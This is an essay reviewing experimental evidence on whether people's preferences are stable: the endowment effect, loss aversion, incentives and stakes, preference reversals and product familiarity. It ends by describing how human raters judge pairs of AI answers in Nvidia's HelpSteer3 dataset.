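Plott and Zeiler argued in 2005 that people don't need long experience to close the gap if they understand the procedure. They used a common method in which each person names a price, the experimenter draws another at random, and a trade takes place at the random price if it is at least as good for the person as the one they named. Sellers may wrongly think that they will receive the price they name, as in ordinary bargaining, and so ask for more than their true value. Plott and Zeiler explained the procedure carefully, gave people paid practice with lotteries, and kept their answers anonymous. They found no gap for mugs.

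If they are right, the gap arose because people misstated their preferences, and it is little evidence of whether those preferences were settled. The training taught people about the procedure but nothing about mugs. In 2007 the same researchers argued similarly that people in the exchange test had kept their goods because of cues in how experimenters handed them over.

In a 2011 reply, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden pointed out that people in the 2005 experiment had shown a large gap for the practice lotteries, a result Plott and Zeiler had not included in their paper. They repeated the procedure and found no gap for mugs but a lasting one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler answered that the lottery rounds were part of the training, so it was unfair to use them as a test.

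That defence has some force, because people who are still learning the rules will make mistakes. But if training had removed the misunderstanding, the gap should also have faded during the practice rounds. Another possible explanation is that people find a mug easier to value than a lottery, so training helps them report a value for the mug but can't supply one for the lottery. The 2007 auctions are consistent with this explanation. Loomes and colleagues gave their students practice and then real auctions with vouchers of known value, and broke the task into yes-or-no questions, yet the students still began with a gap of £1.46 for the $ bet.

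The dispute is still open. Zeiler (2018), in *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?*, reviews more than 150 studies and concludes that no theory deserves to be called the leading one. She is a party to the dispute, but she accepts that the 2011 reply seriously challenged earlier work. Ericson and Fuster consider loss aversion the leading explanation. Cason and Plott found systematic errors in the prices people name under the random-price procedure and urged caution about inferring unusual preferences from them. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* argues that such misunderstandings do not cause the gap.

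### Is the gap caused by loss aversion?

If loss aversion causes the gap, practice might close it by making people mind their losses less. Loss aversion also predicts something that researchers can check without any practice: people who are more loss-averse should show a larger gap. In one standard model that Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, discuss, the gap for a simple lottery ticket is

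WTA ÷ WTP = (1 + *ηλ*) ÷ (1 + *η*)

where *λ* is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases, and *η* is how much people care about gains and losses compared with what they end up with. If *η* is 1, someone for whom losses count double has a ratio of 1.5, and someone for whom they count triple has a ratio of 2.

Chapman and colleagues tested the prediction in four surveys with 4,000 American adults, chosen to represent the population and paid according to their answers. Each person both bought and sold lottery tickets. The researchers also measured loss aversion in several ways, such as asking how large a loss people would risk for an equal chance of a gain. They used lotteries so that all gains and losses would be in money, which should have made a link easier to find.

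People again wanted more to sell a ticket than they would pay for it, but the size of this gap had little to do with how loss-averse a person was. The result held when Chapman and colleagues corrected for careless answers. But Dean and Ortoleva (2019) found a link among students, and Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022) found one among non-students in Germany who valued a physical object. Chapman and colleagues also saw hints of a link among people who scored in the top 5 to 10% on a measure of intelligence, which might explain why Dean and Ortoleva found one among students. Fehr and Kübler (2022) found no link in a representative German sample, although they used hypothetical bets.

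If people had settled values, those who like a ticket more than most should both ask more to sell it and pay more to buy it. In the American surveys, however, willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) were either unrelated or weakly negatively related.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people have no preferences about the tickets. One of the theories that Chapman and colleagues favour holds that people are unsure what a ticket is worth and act cautiously, selling only at the top of the range they consider possible and buying only at the bottom. As a simplified illustration, let *m* be the middle of a person's range and *w* the distance from the middle to either end. Then

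WTA = *m* + *w* and WTP = *m* − *w*

and across people

covariance of WTA and WTP = variance of *m* − variance of *w*

If everyone were equally unsure, *w* would be the same for all, and people with higher buying prices would also have higher selling prices. The two prices are unrelated across people when people differ as much in how unsure they are as in how much they like the ticket. On this account, practice that helped people make up their minds would shrink *w* and bring each person's two prices closer together. Loomes and colleagues saw the average gap shrink over six rounds, but the differences between individual students' buying and selling prices remained almost as widely spread as at the start.

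## Experiments that raise the stakes

The students in these auctions stood to win or lose a few pounds, so they may not have thought hard about what a ticket was worth to them. Anyone who expects higher stakes to make such preferences more stable assumes that people try harder when more depends on their answers and that trying harder makes the answers more consistent, but either assumption could be true without the other.

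### Effort and skill

Economists usually pay participants according to how well they do, because they assume people won't think carefully for free. Psychologists tend to assume that participants already want to do well. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied participants' pay. Most often, average performance did not change. Where pay did help, the gain usually came from paying something rather than nothing, and raising the pay further was more likely to make no difference. They chose the studies informally and say readers may treat the review as a collection of conjectures.

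They explain the mixed results by comparing thinking with factory production, which needs capital as well as labour. Mental effort is the labour, and the skills, rules and tricks that a person brings to the task are the capital. Someone looking for the cheapest route through a network of towns can add up the cost of every route, which takes a lot of effort, or work backwards from the destination, which takes much less. If she doesn't know the second method and the network is large, paying her more won't help much.

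This explains why money can improve performance on one task but not on a similar one. Libby and Lipe asked people to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Participants who earned money for correct answers worked about three minutes longer than those paid a flat fee. They recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, but were only slightly better at recognising the checks in a list (16.3 against 15.8).

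Extra effort can even make people less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades who had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. People who earned nothing for accuracy mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned ten cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

Practice can sometimes substitute for higher pay because it builds skill. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate by Smith and Walker that one session of experience in a type of auction moved bids towards the theoretical benchmark about as much as multiplying the pay by ten.

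### A month's income for a right answer

Few of these studies paid enough to matter much to the participants. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, made large bonuses affordable by running their experiment in Nairobi, with 1,236 university students. Each student answered two questions for no bonus, then two of another kind, one of which the computer picked to count for money. Depending on the session, a correct answer earned either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), which is typical laboratory pay, or 13,000 shillings ($130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

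Each question tested one of four well-known errors:

- **Intuitive reasoning.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- **Base-rate neglect.** One per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096), or about 7.8%. Most people guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is.
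- **Contingent reasoning.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. To check, one must turn over the 8 and the brown card, but people often turn over the green one.
- **Anchoring.** Students generated an arbitrary number, around 20 or around 80, from their phone number and year of birth. They judged whether the answer to a factual question, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below it. Then they gave their own estimate.

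The base-rate neglect and contingent reasoning tasks also had easier versions. The easier base-rate task used numbers of women and a diagram instead of percentages, and the easier reasoning task used drinkers in a bar who might be under age instead of cards.

| Task | Correct at standard pay | Extra time taken at high pay | Change in correct answers at high pay | Largest improvement the data allow |
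|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive reasoning | 38% | 35% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 11% | 47% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, numbers of women | 25% | 52% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Contingent reasoning, cards | 19% | 30% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Contingent reasoning, drinkers | 59% | 28% | +2.8 | 14 |

The students took the high pay seriously, spending about 40% longer on the questions than at standard pay. Standard pay made no difference to the time they spent compared with no pay. But performance improved by more than chance would usually produce only on the intuitive-reasoning questions, and more than half of those answers were still wrong. Estimates for the easier versions of the other tasks are less precise, so improvements there may have gone undetected.

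Anchoring was about as strong at high pay as at standard pay. Each extra point on the arbitrary number raised the students' estimates by an average of 0.49 at standard pay and 0.51 at high pay. With a month's income at stake, a student who drew 80 therefore guessed about 30 higher than one who drew 20. The data are consistent with a modest weakening, to perhaps 0.35, but not with the effect vanishing.

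The weak link between effort and accuracy helps explain these results. Within each level of pay, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. High pay added 72 seconds on average, which would raise accuracy by little more than one point if the relationship were causal. Enke and colleagues suggest that solving these problems requires looking at them in the right way, and that extra effort does not easily lead students to do so. The bat-and-ball problem is an exception because a student can easily test the tempting answer. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120.

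The results also surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 forecasters, mostly experimental economists, to predict them. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with standard pay and by another 25% with high pay.

The experiment is good evidence that high stakes alone don't remove errors. But Plott claimed only that incentives work together with practice, and the students got no feedback and almost no practice. They also had to answer in one sitting, while someone deciding how to spend a month's income would normally have time to ask a friend.

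### Questions without a right answer

Enke and colleagues deliberately picked problems with a correct answer. Infante and colleagues pointed out that a mug has no correct value, so researchers have to ask whether higher stakes make people give the same valuation in response to equivalent questions.

Higher stakes could make valuations look tidier without passing that test. Suppose a person's stated price for a mug is

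price = *v* + *q* + *e*

where *v* is what she would say on average across many ways of asking, *q* is how far this particular question pushes her answer up or down, and *e* is a random slip. Careful thought should shrink *e*. If a selling question adds £2 and a buying question takes away £1, her average prices will still be £3 apart however careful she is. Camerer and Hogarth report evidence that fits this pattern. Irwin and colleagues raised the stakes in the random-price procedure that Plott and Zeiler later used for mugs. The spread of people's valuations fell by half, but the average did not move.

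Of the four Nairobi tasks, anchoring is the closest to a valuation. Few people know how long sunlight takes to reach Jupiter, so the students had to estimate it from whatever was in front of them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's account, people price a gamble in a similar way, starting from the largest prize and adjusting too little. Stakes of a month's income did not weaken the anchor, which suggests that high stakes may not make valuations more stable either. However, Camerer and Hogarth list anchoring among the errors that pay has reduced in some studies, and Enke and colleagues note that the evidence for anchoring in valuations is mixed.

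Using real money in an experiment matters more than raising the amount. Cummings, Harrison and Rutström asked people whether they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator. When the question was hypothetical, 31% said they would, but only 9% bought when they had to pay. People also tend to be more generous and take more risks with imaginary money. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people have other goals in an experiment, such as seeming generous or pleasing the researcher, and that real money partly displaces these goals. People's hypothetical answers may therefore differ from their real preferences even when those preferences are stable.

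Stakes can also change what people want. Enke and colleagues cite experiments, including those by Binswanger and by Holt and Laury, in which choices about risk or bargaining changed a great deal as the sums grew. A woman who gladly bets £5 on a coin toss may refuse to bet £5,000, and both choices may reflect the same settled attitude to risk. Her refusal of the larger bet therefore doesn't show that she was careless in accepting the smaller one.

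### Preference reversals for real money

Preference reversals are a better test because they compare two answers from the same person. Most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's evidence came from students making imaginary bets, and economists suspected that the effect would disappear with real payment. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott described experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the experiments failed to do so. Collins and James (2015) describe the reversals as robust to the changes in method that Grether and Plott introduced, although Cox and Grether later reduced them in repeated markets.

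Grether and Plott even found that reversals were stronger when people played for money. That finding is less secure, because it depends on a measure that can rise for other reasons. Researchers usually count how many of the people who choose the P bet, the one with a high chance of a modest win, put a higher price on the $ bet, the long shot. Suppose everyone has a settled preference but slips 10% of the time when choosing and 10% of the time when pricing. Then 9% of people will choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher, whatever the mix of tastes. If half of them truly prefer the P bet, 50% will choose it and the measure is

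0.09 ÷ 0.50 = 18%

If only a fifth truly prefer it, 26% will choose it and the measure is

0.09 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 35%

Real money could therefore make reversals seem more common just by making the $ bet more popular. It is safer to conclude only that paying people did not eliminate reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a test on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. Over ten weeks, 44 people played 53 complete games, each lasting one to four hours. Seven of the players worked as dealers. Players chose between bets in 20 pairs and then priced all 40 bets one at a time.

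Half of the pairs were made up of bets on which a player would gain on average. In these pairs, players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the $ bet. They chose the $ bet 255 times, and put a higher price on the P bet in only 25 of those cases (10%).

The other pairs were bad bets, made by swapping wins and losses. One bet offered a 1/12 chance to win 24 chips and an 11/12 chance to lose 12. The other offered a 10/12 chance to win 5 and a 2/12 chance to lose 79. Players who started from the largest loss and adjusted too little would pay too much to avoid the second bet, even if they had preferred it when choosing. In 85 of the 112 cases (76%) where players chose the bet with the larger loss, they ranked it lower when pricing. Gamblers might overprice good bets simply to keep them and enjoy the game, but that motive would have worked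 against the reversals on bad bets. The result for bad bets is less certain, though, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out about a third of the responses, usually because players had priced one bet of a pair as good and the other as bad.

Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the source of the bias was "cognitive, not motivational". The casino experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first seems, because the players chose how much their chips were worth. They could have played for $5 a chip, but nobody chose even $1. In 32 of the 53 games a chip was worth five cents, so a bet with an expected value of nine chips was worth 45 cents. The biggest loss in any game was $82.75. The experiment shows that reversals occur among people who gamble by choice with their own money, but it did not test very high stakes.

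### Par on the professional golf tour

Professional golfers combine high stakes with long experience and close familiarity with their task. Tournaments on the PGA Tour, the main American circuit, had an average prize fund of about $5 million in 2008, and the winner typically takes 18%. A golfer's prize depends on his total strokes over 72 holes, so a stroke saved is worth the same on any hole. Each hole also has a "par", the number of strokes a professional often needs, but par has no effect on the prize money.

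Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, tested whether par affects golfers anyway. If a golfer dislikes finishing a hole over par more than he enjoys finishing under it, he should try harder on a putt to make par than on one for a birdie, which is one stroke under par. In their model, he puts in effort until

extra cost of effort ÷ extra chance of holing the putt = 1 for a birdie putt, or *λ* for a par putt

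where *λ* again measures loss aversion. If *λ* is above 1, he should hole par putts more often than birdie putts of the same difficulty.

Pope and Schweitzer studied more than 2.5 million laser-measured putts by 421 golfers between 2004 and 2009. After adjusting for distance, they found that golfers holed putts for birdie or better about 2 percentage points less often than other putts. With their most detailed adjustments, the gap between birdie and par putts was 3 points. They also matched 2,828 pairs of par and birdie putts that golfers had hit on the same hole, in the same round, from within an inch of each other. Golfers holed 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts.

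The detailed data matter because par putts are often a golfer's second putt on the green, and he may have learned from the first. Adjusting for earlier putts reduced the gap by about a quarter. Golfers may also learn from watching a short approach shot roll. When Pope and Schweitzer looked only at holes where the approach shot was too long for this, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, still clearly different from zero. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect learning about the green.

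These small differences add up over a tournament. Golfers in the data took about 1.64 putts for every one they holed, or roughly 118 over 72 holes, and about 47 of these were for birdie. A gap of 2 to 3 percentage points would add about one stroke to a golfer's tournament score, and a gap of 0.7 points would add about a third of a stroke. Both figures assume that he could hole birdie putts as often as par putts if he tried as hard.

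Golfers get immediate feedback on every putt, but it is too noisy to reveal the mistake. A golfer who holes around 80% of his putts would need to compare roughly 2,800 of each kind to reliably notice a 3-percentage-point difference, which is about 60 tournaments' worth of birdie putts. Like the bidders in repeated auctions, golfers correct only the errors they can see are hurting them.

The gap was largest in the first round and less than half as large in the fourth. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that golfers think less about par late in a tournament, when they can compare themselves with their rivals. Higher stakes could also help narrow the gap, since the prize money is closest in the final round.

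The golfers' behaviour is a mistake by their own standard, because they want to finish in the fewest strokes. A dislike of going over par can be entirely stable, so the behaviour doesn't show that they make up their preferences on the green. But high stakes and long experience have not stopped par, which is irrelevant to their goal, from affecting how well they play.

### What low stakes can explain

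Low stakes probably account for some of the disorder in people's answers. When little depends on what they say, people give more scattered valuations, say they would buy things that they wouldn't pay for, and give quick wrong answers to problems they could have checked. A researcher who finds these faults in a hypothetical survey can reasonably suspect that the respondents had no reason to be careful.

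Low stakes are a poor explanation for errors that lean consistently in one direction. Preference reversals persisted when Grether and Plott paid people, and a month's income did not reduce the influence of an arbitrary number on people's answers. The evidence is weaker at the highest stakes. Enke and colleagues paid a month's income for answers to questions of fact and logic, not preference. The casino players did answer two equivalent questions about their preferences, but they mostly risked five-cent chips. Plott could still argue that people would give matching answers if they had both a month's income at stake and plenty of practice, since none of these experiments tested that combination.

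## Familiar and unfamiliar goods

People usually get to know goods by buying them, so it is hard to separate the effects of familiarity from those of practice at choosing. Coupey and Narayanan (1992), in *The Value and Valuation of Knowledge Components in Decision Making for Choice*, treat knowledge of a product and knowledge of ways to choose as separate parts of expertise. A commuter may know every model of bus in her city. If familiarity steadies preferences on its own, her opinions about buses should depend less on how she is asked than a visitor's, although neither has ever bought a bus.

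### What familiarity might add

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe two parents shopping for a baby stroller. The first has never owned one. He notices that some strollers are heavy and others light, but he can't tell whether a heavy one would be more stable or just harder to steer. The second, who used to own a heavy stroller, is certain she wants a light one and looks at nothing else.

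She may be certain because she has learned how much weight matters to her. Suppose the light stroller is 3 kg lighter and costs £40 more. It is worth buying if she values each kilogram saved at more than

£40 ÷ 3 ≈ £13.30

If the new parent's figure varies between £5 and £25, depending on what the question brings to mind, he could choose either stroller. If hers stays between £18 and £22, she will take the light one however the shop presents the choice. But if the light one costs £60 more, the break-even figure is £20, which is within her range, so she may waver too. Knowing which features matter makes most choices steadier, but not necessarily the close ones.

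She may instead remember only a verdict, such as "the light one was good". That would help her with the same model or a similar one, but not with a three-wheeled stroller she has never seen. Or she may remember what it was like to drag the heavy stroller up a flight of stairs. That memory could change which stroller she prefers and make her surer of that preference.

If people have stable weights for a product's features, those weights should show up in any task. *Product Category Familiarity and Preference Construction* (Coupey, Irwin and Payne, 1998) compared choosing between options with matching, in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally attractive, as in Slovic's problem about road-safety programmes. In each of three studies, the difference between choosing and matching depended on how familiar the product category was. The constructive view predicts a pattern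 like this, because someone without a settled weight has to take one from the task. The pattern does not mean that the two tasks agree for familiar products, however, and familiar categories may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, such as price or complexity.

The effect of familiarity can also depend on the task. *Product Familiarity and Learning New Information* (1984) reanalysed an earlier experiment on how much shoppers learned about the products they saw. People who knew the category better learned more when they rated every product, but people with moderate familiarity learned the most when they had to choose one. A likely reason is that shoppers who know what they want can quickly rule out most products. They may choose consistently and still miss a new feature that would have changed their minds.

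### Choosing between unpleasant noises

To separate familiarity from practice at choosing, Hoeffler and Ariely used something nobody already had an opinion about, harsh noises somewhat like an emergency broadcast alert. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points they were worth, and 84 students earned most of their pay by collecting points. Louder noises were generally worth more points.

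All the students first heard a sample of the noises. They then went through 20 rounds of one of four kinds of experience:

| Group | Heard each noise | Chose between noises | Faced real trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No, only read a description | No | No |
| Trial | Yes | No | No |
| Easy choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an easy choice, the two noises were identical except that one earned fewer points. A hard choice might be between 0.15 points for six seconds at loudness 6 and 0.40 points for six seconds at loudness 7.

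Everyone then made the same 45 choices between pairs of ten new noises and heard each noise they picked. For each choice, they moved a pointer to show how sure they were. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten noises to show how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a noise that she later rated below the alternative. Random choices would produce violations about half the time.

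Comparing the trial and information groups is the cleanest test of familiarity, because they differed only in whether people heard the 20 noises. People who had heard them made their later choices faster, but the two groups did not differ significantly in total violations. The information group had heard the opening sample, though, so they may not have differed much in familiarity.

The other planned comparisons of total violations were not significant either. Hoeffler and Ariely still conclude that hard trade-offs settle people's preferences, mainly because of how violations changed over the 45 choices. In the trial group, the rate fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. Violations also fell significantly in the information and easy-choice groups, but not in the hard-choice group. A reasonable interpretation is that the hard-choice students had already worked out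 what they wanted and so had less left to learn, but the comparisons of totals don't confirm this.

Violations could fall even if preferences were not settling. Suppose a student's tastes drifted throughout the session, so that loud noises bothered her less and less. Her last choices would match her final ratings better than her first choices would, because she made the last ones closer to the time of the ratings. Asking for the ratings again a week later would help to tell drift from settling.

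### Confidence without consistency

Students in the easy-choice group were the most confident in their preferences, and those in the hard-choice group were the least confident. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that easy choices made choosing between noises seem simple, while hard choices taught people something about their preferences and also how difficult the choices were. The trial group's confidence started high and fell as they faced real trade-offs, while the information group's started low and rose.

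In a second study, 182 students looked at pairs of microwaves, running shoes, computers, televisions and bicycles, all familiar products. Half of them chose from each pair and half only read the descriptions. Everyone then estimated how much each feature would matter to an average student, and gave a range around the estimate to show how sure they were. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges. Hoeffler and Ariely call the difference marginally significant (*p* = 0.055), but that figure corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.11. The ranges measure confidence, so they can't show whether anyone's choices had become more consistent.

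A third study measured both. Thirty-nine students chose one microwave from each of 12 sets of three and stated how important price, capacity and power were to them. A few minutes later, they rated all six microwaves used in the study. Over the 12 rounds they became faster and much surer about how important the features were. Their choices contradicted their later ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings roughly two-thirds of the time, so the students started out only a little better than chance.

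Confidence rose with consistency in the microwave study, but the noise experiment shows that confidence can be highest where people have had the least demanding experience. Sela and Simonson (2025) similarly argue in *The feeling of preference* that the feeling of having a preference depends on more than how strong or easily retrieved the underlying preference is. Asking people how sure they are is therefore not a reliable way to find out whose answers would stay the same.

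### Putting a price on things nobody buys

Environmental economists often ask people to value unfamiliar goods, such as clean rivers, that have no market price. If familiarity matters, the gap between WTA and WTP should be wider for these goods than for things people buy in shops. Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies that had measured both prices for the same good. On average, WTA was 3.28 times WTP overall and 6.23 times WTP for environmental goods. They analysed the logarithm of the ratio, which keeps a few studies with very large gaps from dominating the results.

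The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and other goods that people don't buy in markets. It was also smaller when people had experience of valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials in the experiment. Hypothetical questions and weak methods did not fully explain the gap, although procedures that gave people a reason to answer honestly reduced it. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz and McConnell had found no such reduction. Both meta-analyses found smaller gaps among students than among other people, which is evidence against blaming the anomalies on the inexperience of student subjects.

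The difference between types of good fits the idea that familiarity settles people's values, but it has other possible causes. A wetland has no close substitute, so people can reasonably ask a great deal to give it up, even if they know exactly what they want. Some people may also feel that it is wrong to accept money for the loss of a wetland, though not for a mug, and name a huge sum as a way of refusing.

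Brown, Kingsley and colleagues avoid some of these problems by checking whether people's choices are consistent with each other, in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods* (2008). Their respondents made a long series of choices between pairs of goods, or between a good and a sum of money. Someone who prefers a park to a bicycle and a bicycle to £100 should not prefer £100 to the park. Choices about private goods were only slightly more reliable than choices about public goods. Choices between a good and money were more reliable than choices between two goods.

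Practice also seems to have helped. Brown and colleagues report that people answered faster and more consistently as they went through the series, which came in random order. People learned little about the goods from the questions, so they were probably getting better at the task or making up their minds about what they already knew. The small difference between private and public goods also suggests that having bought something before makes such simple choices only slightly more consistent.

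### Practising the valuation question

A common way to find out what people would pay for a public good is to name a price and ask whether they would pay it. In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended asking this once, on the assumption that people already know their answer. To get more information from each person, many researchers ask again, at a higher price if the person accepted the first and a lower one if they refused.

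If people have settled values, the first price should make no difference. Suppose 60% of one group would pay £20, and half of those would also pay £40. Then

share willing to pay £40 = 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%

In a second group, who hear £40 as their first price, 30% should also accept it. If 45% accept, the opening price has probably influenced their answers. They may have taken £40 as a hint about what the project costs, or as a sensible amount to give. Such anchoring was a standard finding in surveys with two questions.

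In *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008) tested whether repetition would remove the usual bias and anchoring in surveys with two questions. With their design, both disappeared. They concluded that people's answers converge on what standard theory predicts as they repeat the task. They rejected the view that people have well-formed values from the start, and the view that an arbitrary first number shapes their answers.

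These results support Plott's hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence about familiarity, because repetition gave people practice in answering valuation questions, not direct experience of the good. If unfamiliarity with the good had caused the anchoring, practice with the questions alone should not have removed it. Practice may have helped people understand the questions, and it may also have encouraged them to keep their answers consistent.

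### Being told that you know a lot

What people know about a public good, and what they think they know, both affect how much they will pay for it. In the field experiment reported in *The value of familiarity*, LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues told some respondents exactly how accurate their knowledge of a public good was before asking what they would pay for it. This raised well-informed people's willingness to pay by $85 to $129 but had no such effect on the less informed. An earlier version of the study (2013) put the increase at $150 to $200, so its size is uncertain.

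Well-informed respondents stated values about a hundred dollars higher when they learned how good their knowledge was, although they had the same facts about the good either way. Familiarity alone therefore did not fix their values. A defender of settled preferences could reply that people who are unsure of their facts sensibly offer less, as Kling, List and Zhao's theory implies, and that the feedback made these respondents surer. The feedback may also have flattered them, or made them feel that a well-informed person ought to give more.

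The same project covered cold-water corals in the deep sea, which people can't experience directly. LaRiviere and colleagues found that knowledge of the corals had a qualitatively similar effect to experience of another public good. In these surveys, reading about a good may therefore affect people's answers in much the same way as seeing it. But the effects compared were on how much people say they will pay, and a higher amount isn't necessarily a more stable one.

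### Learning how a loss feels

People can't easily learn from reading how they will feel after giving something up. If they overestimate how much a loss will hurt, those who have experienced many losses might ask a lower price for their belongings. List offered this as an explanation for his novice collectors' change of behaviour.

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested whether people make this mistake. Their first study had 54 participants and used a card-guessing game rigged so that players finished either $4 up or $4 down. Some participants played with $5 from the experimenter, while others watched and predicted how they would have felt. The watchers expected a loss to affect their mood more than an equal gain would, but the players who lost were much less unhappy than the watchers predicted. The winners were no happier than the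 losers, although with only about 25 players the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In a second study, 51 students each received $5 and then stood to win another $5 or lose $3 on a single coin toss. In a pre-test, 16 of 21 people had refused to risk $3 for the chance to win $5. On average, they would risk only $1.86, which amounts to weighing a loss about 2.7 times as heavily as a gain (5 ÷ 1.86). The students predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5. The winners felt about as happy as they had expected, but the losers felt happier than expected, both immediately and ten minutes later.

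The losers had not foreseen how they would view the loss. Kermer and colleagues asked some students what they expected to think about and, afterwards, what they had thought about. Among the dozen or so who lost, about 63% expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29% did. About 42% expected to think about the $2 they still had, but 75% did.

Critics could object that people mind less about losing money that an experimenter has just given them. Kermer and colleagues reply that people in endowment-effect experiments quickly come to treat gifts as their own, and that the gift was part of their point because it gave losers an easy consolation they had failed to foresee. Kermer and colleagues used small sums, but there is some evidence from larger ones. *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (Merkle, 2019) uses surveys of investors from 2008 to 2010, when share prices rose and fell sharply.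 Investors reacted about 2.2 times as strongly to expected losses as to expected gains, but only about 1.2 times as strongly to experienced losses as to experienced gains. In their review, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse they are when deciding.

Ordinary life doesn't necessarily correct the error. Kermer and colleagues argue that people console themselves after a loss without noticing, so they learn little from it. To learn, they would also need to recognise that a new loss resembles an old one and remember accurately how the old one felt. Kermer and colleagues think repeated losses of the same kind within a short time might teach them, and cite List's card traders as an example. This would explain why trading several times a month mattered in List's data while years in the hobby did not.

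If this is right, it is one of the better cases for Plott's idea of discovery. How a person will feel after selling a mug is largely a fact about her, and she can be wrong about it and can learn it. But neither the coin-toss study nor the card-game study checked whether people who had lost and felt fine were more willing to take the next bet.

### Mugs, gift cards and music

Knetsch's students kept their mugs and chocolate bars although they knew both goods well, so familiarity alone does not remove the endowment effect.

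Colucci, Franco and Valori (2024), in *The endowment effect with different possession times and types of items*, tested whether the effect depends on the type of good or on how long people have owned it. They asked 516 people online about a mug, a $100 Amazon gift card and a three-month subscription to the music service Spotify. A fifth chose between each item and various sums of money. The rest imagined they already owned the item and decided at what price they would give it up, immediately or after a day, a week or a month.

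| Imagined ownership | Mug | Gift card | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not owned | $3.86 | $78.38 | $12.24 |
| Owned, deciding at once | $6.51 | $88.46 | $16.60 |
| Owned for a day | $7.50 | $92.18 | $17.15 |
| Owned for a week | $6.52 | $92.93 | $19.26 |
| Owned for a month | $7.58 | $92.14 | $17.24 |

Colucci and colleagues call the values in the first row WTP, but the people who gave them weren't spending anything. Like the owners, they could end up with either the item or the money, so reluctance to part with cash can't explain why they valued the items less.

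Owners wanted 69% more than non-owners for the mug, 36% more for the subscription and 13% more for the gift card, which had its value printed on it. The smaller percentage gap for the card would make sense if people disagree less about a good when they know its value, but the list of prices also stopped at $100, which left owners of the card little room to ask for more. Any gap for the card is still surprising, since everyone knew how much it would buy.

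Imagining a longer period of ownership did not bring owners' values back towards those of non-owners. For all three items, owners' average value was higher after an imagined month than at the start, although the differences among the owners were mostly small enough to be due to chance and followed no regular pattern. This is a weak test of the effect of time, because nobody owned anything. People read that they had kept the item for a month and were asked to pause for 30 seconds to think about it.

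Spotify subscribers valued the subscription about $3.75 more than other people did, and regular Amazon shoppers valued the gift card about $6 more. Controlling for this hardly changed the effect of ownership, which stayed at about $4.50 for Spotify and fell from $11.80 to $11.01 for the gift card. So differences in use don't explain the gap. However, the analysis assumes that ownership adds the same amount for users and non-users, so it can't show whether the gap is smaller among people who know the service well. Testing that would require comparing the two groups' gaps directly, preferably with real subscriptions and real money.

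## How much experience, familiarity and stake AI raters have

People who rate AI answers usually see each answer only once, whereas Spotify subscribers can draw on months of listening when they value a subscription. How settled the raters' judgments are likely to be depends on how developers organise the work, which varies considerably.

### The rating task

The chip company Nvidia has published an unusually full description of its task. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected judgments on more than 40,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, a rater followed these steps:

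1. She read a prompt, which is a user's question or request, often with the conversation that led up to it.
2. She checked whether to skip it. The guidelines told raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, for example.
3. She read two answers by different language models, averaging about 1,700 characters each.
4. She scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness.
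5. She marked one of the answers as slightly better, better or much better, or marked neither as valid.
6. She justified her choice in a sentence or two.

The guidelines also ranked helpfulness first, followed by correctness and clarity, and allowed length and complexity only as tiebreakers. Raters who found two answers equally good had to slightly prefer the shorter one. They could search the internet but not use AI tools.

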